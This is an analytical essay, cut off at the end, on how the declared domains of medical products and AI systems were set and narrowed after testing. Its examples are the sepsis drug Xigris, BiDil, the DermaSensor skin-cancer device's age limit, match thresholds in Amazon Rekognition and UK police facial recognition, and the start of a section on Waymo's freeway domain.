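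The FDA approved Xigris on 21 November. The FDA's approval page, *Drotrecogin alfa (activated)*, gives the indication as adults with severe sepsis "who have a high risk of death (e.g., as determined by APACHE II)". The wording sets no cut-off, but doctors generally took it to mean an APACHE II score of 25 or more. The score was awkward to use as a boundary at the bedside. Doctors vary considerably in how they calculate it, according to the review *Is the Current Management of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Really Evidence Based?*, and a patient's age alone can move the total. The score's designers meant it to estimate the risk of death among critically ill patients, not to decide who should get a particular drug.

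As a condition of approval, Lilly had to test Xigris in the patients the FDA had left out. The agency had asked its advisers whether a broad approval would make such a trial harder to run, presumably because doctors hesitate to give a placebo when an approved drug exists. The same difficulty now applied to trials in the sicker patients. The follow-up studies Lilly agreed to covered lower-risk adults, children and patients taking heparin, but included no new placebo trial in the adults for whom the drug was approved.

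### Testing both parts of the domain

The trial in lower-risk adults, called ADDRESS, was meant to enrol 11,444 patients. Researchers stopped it after 2,640 because it had little chance of showing a benefit. Among patients given the drug, 18.5 percent died, compared with 17.0 percent of those given placebo, and serious bleeding during the infusion was twice as common on the drug (Gupta, Milbrandt and Chelluri, 2006, *Drotrecogin alfa (activated) should not be used in patients with severe sepsis*). These results supported the FDA's decision to leave lower-risk patients out of the approval.

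ADDRESS also gave an early hint about the sicker patients. Doctors could enrol someone with a high score if they judged the risk of death to be low, and 324 patients with scores of 25 or more entered this way. Among them, 29.5 percent of those given the drug died, compared with 24.7 percent of those given placebo, the opposite of the pattern in PROWESS. But the patients on the drug happened to be older and more often had several failing organs. Gupta and colleagues thought the comparison supported only very limited conclusions, and still considered Xigris well supported for high-risk patients.

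A later review, *Drotrecogin alfa (activated) in severe sepsis*, pooled the two trials. Among patients with scores of 25 or more, the risk of death on the drug was 0.90 times the risk on placebo, with a margin of error from 0.54 to 1.49. That range includes both a large benefit and serious harm.

The European approval of Xigris was subject to annual review, and in 2007 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) concluded that there was enough doubt to require another placebo trial. Lilly paid for the trial, PROWESS-SHOCK, and Ranieri, Thompson and colleagues (2012) reported the results in *Drotrecogin Alfa (Activated) in Adults with Septic Shock*. It enrolled 1,697 patients whose blood pressure needed continuing drug support, nearly all of whom had more than one failing organ. The researchers chose hospitals that did not regularly use Xigris, so that few patients in the placebo group would receive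 it.

After 28 days, 223 of 846 patients had died on the drug (26.4 percent) and 202 of 834 on placebo (24.2 percent). The margin of error ran from an 8 percent reduction in the risk of death to a 28 percent increase, so it excluded a benefit as large as the 19 percent reduction in PROWESS. Before the trial began, the researchers had also named patients with scores of 25 or more as a subgroup, which allowed a direct test of the FDA's chosen domain. By 90 days, 42.6 percent of these patients had died on the drug and 42.3 percent on placebo, so the earlier 13-point advantage had disappeared.

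Lilly withdrew Xigris worldwide on 25 October 2011, as the FDA (2011) announced that day. The European Medicines Agency's *Xigris (drotrecogin alfa (activated)) to be withdrawn due to lack of efficacy* (2011) reports that the company also ended its other trials of the drug. By then doctors had been able to prescribe it for almost ten years.

### Why the first result did not hold up

Luck is the simplest explanation, and it could have inflated the result twice. PROWESS stopped when the difference between the groups was large, and trials that stop then tend to overstate the effect. The FDA then limited its approval to the half of the patients with the better results, which exaggerates an effect for the reasons given in the previous section. The original data also showed signs of weakness. Survival in PROWESS was no longer significantly better after three months, and the FDA's reviewers noticed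 that most of the extra survivors were still in hospital on day 28.

Another possible explanation is that sepsis care improved so much during the decade that Xigris no longer provided any additional benefit, as *Anti-Infective Update*, a newsletter for clinicians, suggested after the withdrawal. The death rate in the placebo group did fall, from 30.8 percent in PROWESS to 24.2 percent in PROWESS-SHOCK, even though every patient in the later trial was in shock. But this explanation fits the sickest patients poorly, because more than 40 percent of those with high scores still died within 90 days, so a useful drug could still have shown an effect.

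*Influence of enrollment sequence effect on observed outcomes* describes a third explanation, a learning curve. In PROWESS the drug appeared to work better in the second and later patients at each hospital than in the first, which might mean that staff needed practice with the protocol. That could help explain why results improved in the second half of the trial, which the change of rules could not explain. However, analysts found this pattern, too, by dividing up the same data. Ranieri and colleagues, several of whom worked for Lilly, wrote that they could not explain why the two trials disagreed.

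The severity cut-off was therefore probably a reasonable answer to the FDA's question of which patients benefited, but the drug may not have helped any of them. Restricting the drug to the sickest patients did protect milder patients from a treatment that caused bleeding and did them no good. It also made the remaining claim look stronger than it had in the full trial, and that claim was not tested again for most of the drug's time on the market.

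### BiDil, a subgroup tested before approval

BiDil combines two old drugs, hydralazine and isosorbide dinitrate, in one pill for heart failure. Researchers tested the combination in male US veterans in the 1980s, and in 1997 the FDA declined to approve it for heart failure patients in general. Peter Carson and colleagues then reanalyzed the veterans' trials and reported in 1999 that the benefit seemed to be concentrated in Black patients.

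At that point the evidence for BiDil was weaker than the evidence for Xigris in the severely ill, because it came from a reanalysis of old trials that had not persuaded the regulator. BiDil's developer, NitroMed, had to run a new trial before it could sell the drug. The African-American Heart Failure Trial, or A-HeFT, enrolled 1,050 patients who identified themselves as Black and added either BiDil or a placebo to their usual treatment. Anne Taylor and colleagues reported in 2004 that 6.2 percent had died on BiDil and 10.2 percent on placebo, and that first hospital admissions for heart failure were a third lower on BiDil. The trial stopped early because of the difference in deaths, so the benefit may be somewhat overstated, as in PROWESS. The FDA approved BiDil for self-identified Black patients in 2005.

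The approval caused a long dispute over the use of race to define the group. Critics argued that race is a crude stand-in for whatever biological or social causes affect the response to the drug, and that a racial label encourages doctors to treat race as biological. The legal scholar Jonathan Kahn pointed out that the company had a financial reason to prefer the narrower group, because the original patent was due to expire in 2007, while a newer patent on the drug's use in Black patients lasted until 2020. Supporters replied that trials had long neglected Black patients and that this trial, co-sponsored by the Association of Black Cardiologists, had found a treatment that saved their lives.

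A-HeFT enrolled only Black patients, so both sides could accept its result. It was a fresh test of whether BiDil works in those patients, but it provided no evidence on whether the drug works less well in anyone else. The case for limiting the approval to Black patients still rested on the reanalysis of the veterans' trials. Researchers tested Xigris in the excluded patients and, years later, in the approved ones, whereas A-HeFT tested BiDil only in the approved ones. A developer needs both tests to defend its claim that a system works within a domain and its choice of where that domain ends.

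### What regulators now accept

The basic international standard is ICH E9, statistical guidance that regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan agreed on in 1998. It treats most subgroup analyses as exploratory and says regulators are unlikely to accept a conclusion about a drug's efficacy or safety based on exploratory subgroups alone. A company that wants to make a firm claim about a subgroup should specify the analysis in the protocol, along with a method for controlling the extra chance of a false positive.

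The FDA's 2019 guidance on "enrichment", the practice of enrolling patients who are more likely to respond, shows how this can work. A company may test a drug both in all patients and in a subgroup named beforehand, dividing the permitted risk of error between the two claims. The subgroup then serves as a fallback domain, but each claim must pass a slightly stricter test. The guidance also discusses including some patients from outside the target group, which would supply the evidence that A-HeFT lacked.

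The EMA's guideline on subgroups, also from 2019, deals more directly with choices made after the results are known. Its criteria include whether the difference has a plausible biological explanation and whether other trials show the same pattern. If the overall trial failed, a promising subgroup is generally a reason to run another trial. If the overall trial succeeded but the balance of benefit and risk looks doubtful for some patients, regulators have more freedom to approve the drug for the rest.

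Xigris belonged to the second group. Its overall result was positive, the bands were in the protocol, and a drug acting on clotting and inflammation could plausibly help the sickest patients most. Regulators could probably still restrict such a drug in the same way today. The EMA's call for replication would give them a reason to ask for a second trial in the patients for whom they planned to approve the drug, but it would not require them to wait for the results before approving it.

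## An AI skin-cancer device and the people it is cleared for

The FDA sets a medical device's declared domain through its "indications for use", a statement that names the condition, the patients and often the intended user. In January 2024 the agency authorized DermaSensor for patients aged 40 and above. This handheld AI device helps family doctors assess suspicious marks on the skin. Its main trial had enrolled patients aged 22 and above, and the device missed two of the seven dangerous lesions in those under 40. The age limit seems to have been set after the trial, but the published record does not prove this.

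### What a maker must file

Most devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In its standard clearance letter, the FDA clears the device only "for the indications for use stated in the enclosure". High-risk devices need full approval, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. DermaSensor took a third route, De Novo, for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk.

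A maker that wants to add a group of patients must normally go back to the FDA, with a new 510(k) for a cleared or De Novo device or a supplement for an approved one. If the change amounts to a new intended use, meaning a new general purpose, the device needs a new De Novo request or full approval instead of a 510(k). Narrowing the patient group can be quicker, because the maker of an approved device can add a warning or contraindication on safety grounds while the FDA is still considering the supplement. To add an indication, the maker has to wait for the FDA's decision.

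### The patients in the trial and on the label

DermaSensor shines white light into a lesion, and its algorithm analyses the light that scatters back at 47 wavelengths. The doctor then sees either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further", which comes with a score from 1 to 10. Venkatesh, Kadakia and Gilbert (2024), in *Learnings from the first AI-enabled skin cancer device for primary care*, describe it as the first AI device the FDA has authorized for non-specialists to use in detecting skin cancer.

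*DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc.* (2024), the consultancy Innolitics' copy of the FDA's decision summary, gives the results of the main trial, DERM-SUCCESS. Thirty family doctors in the United States and Australia scanned 1,579 suspicious lesions on 1,005 patients without seeing the device's output. They biopsied every lesion, and pathologists found 224 cancers, counting severely atypical moles along with melanomas.

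The device flagged 95.5 percent of the cancers (its sensitivity), compared with 83.0 percent for the doctors. It correctly cleared only 20.7 percent of the harmless lesions (its specificity), compared with 54.2 percent for the doctors. To meet the trial's two main goals, the device had to detect more cancers than the doctors, and its sensitivity and specificity had to add up to more than the 100 percent expected from random guessing. It met both goals across all ages, so the company did not need an age limit to pass.

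| Age | Cancers flagged | Harmless lesions cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 5 of 7 (71%) | 47 of 200 (24%) |
| 40–49 | 9 of 9 (100%) | 39 of 170 (23%) |
| 50–59 | 43 of 45 (96%) | 72 of 299 (24%) |
| 60–69 | 62 of 66 (94%) | 89 of 405 (22%) |
| 70–79 | 59 of 60 (98%) | 27 of 214 (13%) |
| 80–89 | 36 of 37 (97%) | 7 of 67 (10%) |

The row for under-40s is the FDA's totals for all patients minus its totals for those aged 40 and above. Leaving out the younger patients raises the sensitivity for all cancers only from 95.5 to 96.3 percent. Sensitivity for melanomas and severely atypical moles rises more, from 87.5 to 90.2 percent, because all seven cancers in the younger group were of these two types. Melanoma is the most dangerous of the three cancers.

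The label has no limit on skin type, although there was little evidence for darker skin. Doctors classify skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, from type I, which always burns in the sun, to type VI, which never does. Types IV to VI made up 27 percent of participants, but only seven of the 1,005 described themselves as Black. The device flagged 32 of 36 melanomas and severely atypical moles in types I to III (89 percent) and 10 of 12 in types IV to VI (83 percent). It correctly identified 22 percent of harmless lesions as harmless in types I to III and 26 percent in types IV to VI.

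Although the label sets no limit on skin type, it also excludes lesions on the palms, on the soles and under the nails, where melanoma in Black people most often appears. The trial's entry rules had already excluded these lesions, so this part of the domain, at least, dates from before the results.

### The timing of the age limit

The trial's recruitment material suggests that the device's original domain was wider. Mayo Clinic's *A Study to Evaluate the DermaSensor Tool on Skin Lesions*, the recruitment page of one trial centre, invites anyone aged 22 and older. For devices, the FDA counts patients under 22 as children, so the trial was in effect open to all adults. According to the timeline in DermaSensor's *Clinical Compendium 2025* (2025), the company finished the trial in 2022. It applied to the FDA in February 2023, and the agency's decision summary of January 2024 describes patients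 aged 40 and above as the "intended use population".

None of these documents shows who chose the age limit of 40 or when, and the FDA's account of the trial results doesn't explain it. A company can plan from the start to sell a device for older patients and still enrol younger ones, for instance to recruit faster. A dated analysis plan would show whether the limit was chosen before the results were known. The public registry probably can't show this, because the company seems to have registered the main trial only after the FDA had made its decision. The trial's entry, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *DermaSensor Study of Primary Care Physician Use of Elastic-Scattering Spectroscopy (ESS)* reproduces, has a higher number than the entry for a follow-up study that began in October 2024, and registry numbers rise over time. DermaSensor is therefore probably a case of narrowing the intended domain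 after testing, but the documents don't establish this.

DermaSensor tested the device on melanoma in both dermatology clinics and family practice, but the label restricts it to physicians who are not dermatologists. The company attributes this limit to the FDA's benefit-risk assessment, which considered only doctors without expertise in skin cancer.

### Whether the results justified it

Two misses among seven lesions are weak evidence that the device works worse in younger people. It missed a total of six melanomas and severely atypical moles in the whole trial. If age made no difference, two or more of those six would fall among the seven younger cases about 1 time in 5. In a separate test, a repeat scan confirmed a negative result only 46 percent of the time, so a second scan might have caught one or both of the lesions missed in younger people.

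Other groups had results at least as poor and stayed in the domain. Among patients over 80, the device flagged two of the three lesions that were melanomas or severely atypical moles. In one of the reader studies, family doctors judged photographs of lesions before and after seeing the device's answer. Their detection of melanoma fell from 63 to 60 percent in patients under 40 and from 73 to 58 percent in patients with type IV skin. Those figures come from four and two lesions respectively, so neither is a sound basis for drawing a boundary.

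A better argument for the age limit is that skin cancer is rare in younger adults. Only 3 percent of the suspicious lesions in patients under 40 were cancer, compared with 16 percent in older patients. A result of "Investigate Further" would have been right about 3 percent of the time in the younger group and 18 percent in the older one. Nearly every young patient the device flagged would have gone to a dermatologist about a lesion that was not cancer. This argument does not depend on the two misses, and a company could have foreseen it before the trial.

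Cancer is also rarer in darker skin, but there the FDA chose a warning instead of an exclusion. According to the label, less evidence exists for melanoma in skin types IV to VI, and doctors should rely mainly on their own concern when deciding whether to refer these patients. The agency justified including them on the grounds that the device had flagged 10 of their 12 melanomas and severely atypical moles, while the trial's doctors, working alone, had caught 8. Doctors who read the warning can see that the evidence is limited, but those who read "aged 40 and above" can't tell that the trial included younger people or how they fared.

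### The further testing

The FDA also required more testing after the device went on sale. Practical Dermatology's *FDA Gives Nod to Marketing DermaSensor for Skin Lesion Evaluation* (2024) reported that the new tests had to cover groups representative of the US population, including groups with few melanomas in the earlier studies. An FDA advisory panel had earlier unanimously favoured including all skin types in studies of such devices. It worried that companies might lose the motivation to collect data on darker skin once they could sell their devices.

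DermaSensor's post-market study began in October 2024. BiotechHunter's *DermaSensor Postmarket Surveillance Study* lists a target of 396 participants and an expected date of April 2027 for the main results, more than three years after the authorization. The entry rules in the National Brain Tumor Society's *DermaSensor Postmarket Surveillance Study* admit patients of any ethnic group with a lesion that might be melanoma, but set no quota for skin type.

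The study may be too small to settle much about darker skin. About 5 percent of the lesions in the main trial's melanoma analysis were melanomas or severely atypical moles. At that rate, 396 participants with one lesion each would have about 20 such lesions. If a quarter of those were in skin types IV to VI, as in the main trial, the study would add about five cases to the existing 12, unless the investigators deliberately recruit such patients.

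It also will not test the age limit, because it admits only patients aged 40 and above. Lilly had to run a trial of Xigris in the patients whom the FDA had left out, but nobody has asked DermaSensor to run a similar trial, so the evidence on younger adults may stay at seven cancers indefinitely.

The FDA has since written similar requirements into its rules for the related devices that dermatologists use, which it reclassified in an order in the Federal Register (2026). According to PolicyRisk's *FDA Downgrades Skin Cancer Gadgets to Speed Up Doctor Tools*, makers must test across age, body site and skin type and analyse the subgroups. The device must also detect at least 90 percent of the lesions most likely to spread, or the maker must justify a lower figure.

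### Approving changes in advance

AI developers often want to retrain a model after release, and a new FDA submission for every version would be slow. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan", in which the maker describes the changes it plans to make. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without filing again.

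The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalized in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, asks the maker for a plan with three parts: a description of each change, the methods for collecting data and for retraining and testing the model, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. The methods include pass criteria, and the maker may not release a retrained model under the plan if it fails them. The maker thus commits to a standard before it knows the results, which is the main attraction of a locked domain.

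Such a plan gives little room to change the domain. Under the guidance, planned changes must keep the device within its intended use, and in most cases within its indications for use too. The exceptions are modest, such as naming additional equipment that works with the device. A plan could allow DermaSensor's maker to retrain the algorithm on more scans of dark skin, which the label already covers, but extending the device's use to 30-year-olds would ordinarily require a new submission. Innolitics' *QZS · Software-Aided Adjunctive Diagnostic Device For Use By Physicians*, a list of authorized devices of this type, shows no such change. Its only entry is the original decision of January 2024.

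### Use and marketing outside the indications

The indications for use restrict the seller much more than the doctor. American law lets doctors use a legally marketed device on any patient for any condition (off-label use). A family doctor can therefore scan a 35-year-old with DermaSensor, although the trial suggests that a positive result would usually be a false alarm. In the company's usability test before the authorization, all 30 clinicians could identify the indications. Half of them were nurses or physician assistants, whom the indications do not mention. The test measured whether clinicians understood the indications, but those who do may still not follow them.

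Companies may not promote a device for a use that the FDA has not authorized, though guidance from January 2025 lets them share sound scientific publications about such uses with doctors if they disclose the device's status. It can be hard to tell sharing from promotion. DermaSensor lists among its main findings that the device ruled out 61 to 77 percent of harmless lesions that had worried patients. For lesions that doctors had found suspicious enough to biopsy, which is much closer to the authorized use, the figure is 21 to 33 percent. According to a footnote, patients chose the lesions in the first study, unlike in the indicated use, and the design was "screening-like", but the device's label states that it is not a screening tool.

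The company publicized the same study in 2024. Healio's *DermaSensor device aids primary care clinicians with identifying skin cancer* (2024) reported the headline result, a sensitivity of 90 percent for the device and 40 percent for clinicians. Independent researchers have also tested the device outside its labeled use. *Prospective evaluation of an AI-enabled elastic scattering spectroscopy device for triage* (Jaklitsch, Chang and colleagues, 2025) studied lesions that patients had identified, this time in dermatology clinics. Such research is legitimate and could eventually support a wider indication. For now, a doctor who remembers only the headline figures may expect the device to rule out cancer in far more harmless lesions than it does in its authorized use.

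The FDA sometimes acts against marketing that exceeds a clearance. In May 2023 it sent a warning letter to iRhythm, which makes the Zio AT wearable heart monitor and uses an algorithm to find abnormal rhythms in the recordings. The agency had cleared the monitor for patients who were not critically ill and did not need real-time monitoring. The company was advertising it as near real-time monitoring for "high-risk" patients, for whom a delayed alert is most dangerous.

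There is limited evidence on how common the problem is. Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023) compared the FDA's clearance summaries for 119 devices with their makers' marketing material, and judged 96 consistent, 8 contentious and 15 (about 13 percent) discrepant. They mainly looked for advertised AI functions that the clearance documents did not mention, so the 13 percent is not an estimate of how often companies promote AI devices for patients outside the indications. They also collected their material in 2022, before the FDA had authorized many of the AI devices now on sale.

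## Facial recognition: citing a different setting after a bad test

The declared domains of Xigris and DermaSensor described patients. In facial recognition, the domain also includes the match threshold, a setting that the customer can often change. Police software compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database of known faces, gives each comparison a similarity score, and reports a possible match if the score is at or above the threshold. After a bad test, a supplier can reply that the tester chose the wrong threshold, and the supplier may be right.

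### What a threshold does

Suppose a police force makes 1,000 searches, 500 for people whose photograph is in the database and 500 for people whose photograph is not. With a threshold of 80, the software misses 10 of the first 500 people and reports a wrong person in 50 of the other searches. Raising the threshold to 99 reduces those false matches to 1 but increases the number of people missed to 100.

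Someone sorting holiday photographs would probably choose the lower threshold, and someone the police might question over a false match would choose the higher one. An accuracy figure therefore holds only at a stated threshold. If the customer chooses the threshold, the supplier's recommended value is a condition in the declared domain, much like dry weather for the delivery robot.

A score of 80 does not mean the match has an 80 percent chance of being correct. Each supplier has its own scale, and thresholds for different algorithms are not directly comparable, according to *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute.

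### The test on members of Congress

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published a test of Rekognition, an image-analysis service that Amazon was selling to police and businesses. *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes how the ACLU used Rekognition to search 25,000 public arrest photographs for every member of the House and Senate, at the default threshold of 80 percent. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members with people who had been arrested. The test cost $12.33. BuzzFeed News reported that Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist at Berkeley, independently verified the results.

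Nearly 40 percent of the falsely matched members were people of colour, who made up 20 percent of Congress. The system falsely matched about 1 in 10 members of colour and 1 in 25 of the others. If ethnicity made no difference, so large a share would occur by chance only once or twice in 100 such tests.

The software was rarely wrong in any single comparison, making one false match for every 480,000. But it compared each member with 25,000 faces, for a total of about 13 million comparisons. Searching a large database gives a rare error many chances to occur, so the database's size is also part of the operating domain.

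### When Amazon recommended 99 percent

Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong setting for police work. Its public figures for that setting changed several times.

| Date | Threshold for police searches | Where the figure appeared |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | 85% | Blog post by Amazon and the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon |
| 26 July 2018, the day of the ACLU's report | At least 95% | Statement by an Amazon spokesperson |
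| 27 July 2018 | At least 99% | Blog post by Matt Wood, Amazon's general manager for AI |
| November 2018 | At least 99%, with human review | Announcement of an updated Rekognition |
| January 2019 | At least 99% | Reply to a second outside test |

The first three dates come from the timeline in ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test*. The November figure comes from *Amazon Rekognition announces updates to its face detection, analysis, and recognition capabilities* (2018), in which AWS, Amazon's cloud division, recommends it for uses "involving civil liberties".

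Wood (2018), in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, presented the 99 percent threshold as established advice that the company would "continue to recommend". According to BGR's *Amazon's Response To Its Mugshot AI Labeling Congressmen As Criminals* (2018), he also wrote that it was in the documentation. That would be a strong defence if the documentation had contained the figure before 26 July, but his statement does not show that it did. Snow told BuzzFeed News that day that Amazon's website recommended 80 percent for recognizing human faces. The dated evidence suggests that Amazon settled on 99 percent, or at least began to publicize it, after seeing the test result, although the company may have published inconsistent advice or a spokesperson may have got a number wrong.

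Amazon's recommendation could still be right even though it came after the test. *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (Route Fifty, 2018) says Amazon repeated the ACLU's test with a larger set of faces and reported that the false matches disappeared. Later figures also suggest that police need a very high setting. AWS's model card for Rekognition cites a laboratory test with good photographs and a threshold of 95. For the demographic group with the most false matches, the software made about one false match in every 830,000 comparisons. At that rate, a search of 25,000 arrest photographs would still return a false match about 3 percent of the time.

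Amazon's evidence was incomplete, however. AWS's reply to the second test, *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, reported no false matches against a set of a million faces at the recommended 99 percent setting, but gave no figure for missed matches. Software that rejected every face would also have no false matches, so police could not tell how useful the setting would be.

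### The audit of gender classification

In the second test, *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) examined software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Rekognition was wrong for 8.66 percent of people overall and 31.37 percent of darker-skinned women, but it made almost no mistakes with lighter-skinned men. Software from Kairos, a smaller supplier, was wrong for 6.60 percent of people overall and 22.50 percent of darker-skinned women.

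AWS replied that guessing gender is "facial analysis", whereas police use facial recognition, which compares one face with another. The two functions use different technology and training data. This is a sound objection to the conclusion that Rekognition would misidentify a third of darker-skinned women in a police search. But the result might still be a warning sign. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued in *About-Face* that poor performance in one function makes poor performance in the other more likely.

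Amazon also sold gender classification, which the audit found worked much worse for one group, so the distinction does not answer the audit's finding. The company replied that the researchers had used a version it had since improved. It had tested the new version on more than 12,000 photographs from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy. The new version may well have been better, but the company's test of it could not refute the audit's results for the earlier version.

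Amazon had repeated its 99 percent recommendation in November 2018, before the audit was published. But the recommendation applied to matching faces, so it had little bearing on mistakes about gender.

### What the product allowed and what police did

Rekognition did not require police to use the recommended 99 percent confidence threshold. Snow pointed out that Amazon did not ask customers what they were using the service for, and that the default threshold was 80 percent for all of them. A police force had to know about the recommendation and change the threshold itself.

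The best-known police customer, Washington County, did not follow it. Route Fifty (2017) had reported that the county's app identified suspects with "no less than 80 percent accuracy", apparently mistaking the threshold for an accuracy rate. According to POGO, Gizmodo found in early 2019 that the county's system had no minimum threshold and showed officers the five best matches, however low their scores. If the person in the photograph was not in the database, all five would be wrong.

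Amazon had helped design this way of working. Wood defended it by saying that people reviewed every lead, and another spokesman spoke favourably of police who were "willing to trade a lower confidence level for more leads". Days earlier, the company had told its critics that police should use a 99 percent confidence level. It then returned to that position in its policy guidelines.

The county's method is defensible because a trained officer can reject a bad suggestion but cannot consider a suspect whom the software has left out. The ACLU's test included no officer to review the matches, so its 28 false matches should not be counted as false accusations. But Amazon could not consistently discredit the test by citing the 99 percent setting while defending a customer that ignored that setting. The ACLU had tested the product at its default setting, and the county's practice was even looser.

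### The moratorium on police use

In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, Amazon banned police from using its facial recognition for a year. It extended the ban in May 2021 "until further notice", according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). The timing suggests that the protests influenced the decision more than either test did.

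The service terms that AWS published in May 2026 still banned police departments from using face comparison in criminal investigations, except to find missing people. Unlike the recommended threshold, the ban is a contract term, and it removes a group of users from the domain. It is less clear whether the ban covers federal investigators, because it applies to "police departments", while other clauses set conditions for any "Law Enforcement Agency", a broader term that would include them.

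Outsiders have questioned whether Amazon is keeping to the moratorium. When Computer Weekly asked about the FBI's use of Rekognition, Amazon said it had not relaxed the moratorium and that the service has many functions unrelated to faces. In 2024 a former employee, Charles Forrest, alleged in a British lawsuit that the company had sold Rekognition to UK police. Amazon denies letting police use face comparison, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*.

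If Amazon lifted the ban, the remaining terms would still require a trained person to examine the evidence before acting on a match, and require police to disclose publicly how they use the system. They would not require a threshold of 99 percent or any other level. In *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence*, AWS still recommends 99 percent where accuracy is important, but lets customers adjust it. The same page quotes Wood comparing the threshold to a pizza oven's temperature and suggesting that governments could specify the level for police.

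### The UK police database

In Britain, a national police body did set the level. UK police forces search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They make around 25,000 searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the interior ministry. The company Cognitec supplies the software, which the ministry upgraded in 2021.

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test it. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mainly actors, extras and police cadets, and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. It made 3,513 searches for people in the database and 3,914 for people not in it. In the table, a false match means a search for someone not in the database returned at least one wrong person.

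| Threshold | Right person found | False matches, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.70 finds another 8 percent of the people who are in the database. It also raises the false-match rate from zero to almost a third overall, and to more than two-thirds for Black women. At 0.80, false matches are about 100 times as common for Black women as for White women (9.9 and 0.1 percent). Lowering the threshold to 0.70 reduces that ratio to about five but widens the gap from 10 percentage points to 57.

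The strictest setting, 0.90, has its own disparity, in missed matches. The software found 98 percent of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91 percent of the White ones and 87 percent of the Black ones. Missed matches matter to crime victims, and to families when the police use the system to look for a missing person.

When the system returns a false match, the police may investigate the wrong person from the database. The laboratory estimated that Black women would make up 9 percent of the top-ranked false matches at a threshold of 0.70 if the searches reflected the ethnicity and sex of people arrested. They account for only about 1 percent of the arrests in the calculation. The figure would differ in practice because the actual database does not contain equal numbers from each group.

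### Raised in one month and reversed in the next

The Home Office published the results on 4 December 2025. Within a week, Wilding and Boffey revealed in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs had known of the bias since September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, had responded at the time by raising the threshold to a level that greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

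The council's documents show that the higher threshold cut the share of searches producing a possible match from 56 to 14 percent. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from about 14,000 searches with a lead to 3,500. The police did lose leads, but these figures include matches to the wrong person as well as correct ones.

In the laboratory's test, the software still found 92 percent of the people it should have at 0.90, so many of the leads the police lost may have been false. Leads may also have fallen because police often search with poor images from security cameras, whereas most of the volunteers' photographs were clear. The laboratory notes that image quality affects the scores and that police may need to adjust the threshold for it. The reported figures do not show which explanation accounts for more of the fall. The police could have investigated this by rerunning searches from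 solved cases at both settings and counting how often each found the right person.

The first change was a sound way to narrow the operating domain after a test, because an independent test had found a problem, the test data covered stricter settings, and the council could impose one on every force. The reversal restored the conditions that had produced the bad result, without any improvement to the software. Officials could still defend the reversal if the lost leads included many serious offenders. As a safeguard, a trained operator and then an investigating officer must check each possible match. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many people they had questioned after a false match.

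The public and the data-protection regulator could not weigh that defence because they did not know about the test. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner said her office had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

The current threshold is still secret, and the Home Office and the police council refused to disclose it to Wilding and Boffey. In its summary, the Home Office puts the correct-match rate at the "operational setting" at over 99 percent. In the laboratory's table, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reach that rate. If the Home Office was referring to these results, between 10 and 72 percent of searches for Black women who were not in the test database returned a false match, depending on which of these thresholds was in use. The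 summary describes the problem as arising "in a limited set of circumstances" and gives no false-match rates.

### The replacement

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm, which it planned to test in police use in early 2026. It also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the current system, and expected the review to start by the end of March 2026. Forces reissued their training on checking matches by eye. A Cognitec representative told Biometric Update that the police had been running an old version and that later ones were more accurate and less biased.

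The Home Office says the replacement can run at settings with no significant differences between groups, but that claim applies only to particular thresholds. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) evaluated an Idemia algorithm for the new national service and analysed group differences in false matches at thresholds below 3052 and in correct matches at thresholds above 3981, on Idemia's scale. The new system could therefore develop the same problem if forces again asked for more leads and officials lowered the threshold.

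London's Metropolitan Police uses a threshold of 0.6 for its live cameras, which run different software. ID Tech reported that an earlier test by the laboratory found no statistically significant bias at that setting, but a significant imbalance at 0.58 and below. Because the threshold is public, outsiders can compare it with the test results, which they cannot do for the national database.

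## Waymo's robotaxis and the freeway

Amazon's customers could change the threshold of its facial recognition software themselves, but Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, owns and runs its whole fleet, so it can take every car off a type of road within a day. It took its cars off freeways in May 2026, after some had driven into closed lanes, and again in November, when California also barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways.

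### The approved domain and the one in use

Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain*, from a file dated 14 August 2026, covers almost everywhere on the company's map of northern and southern California. It includes freeways, city streets, rural roads and car parks, at all speed limits and all hours, and in all rain and fog. The only weather it excludes for driverless cars is widespread snow or ice on the road.

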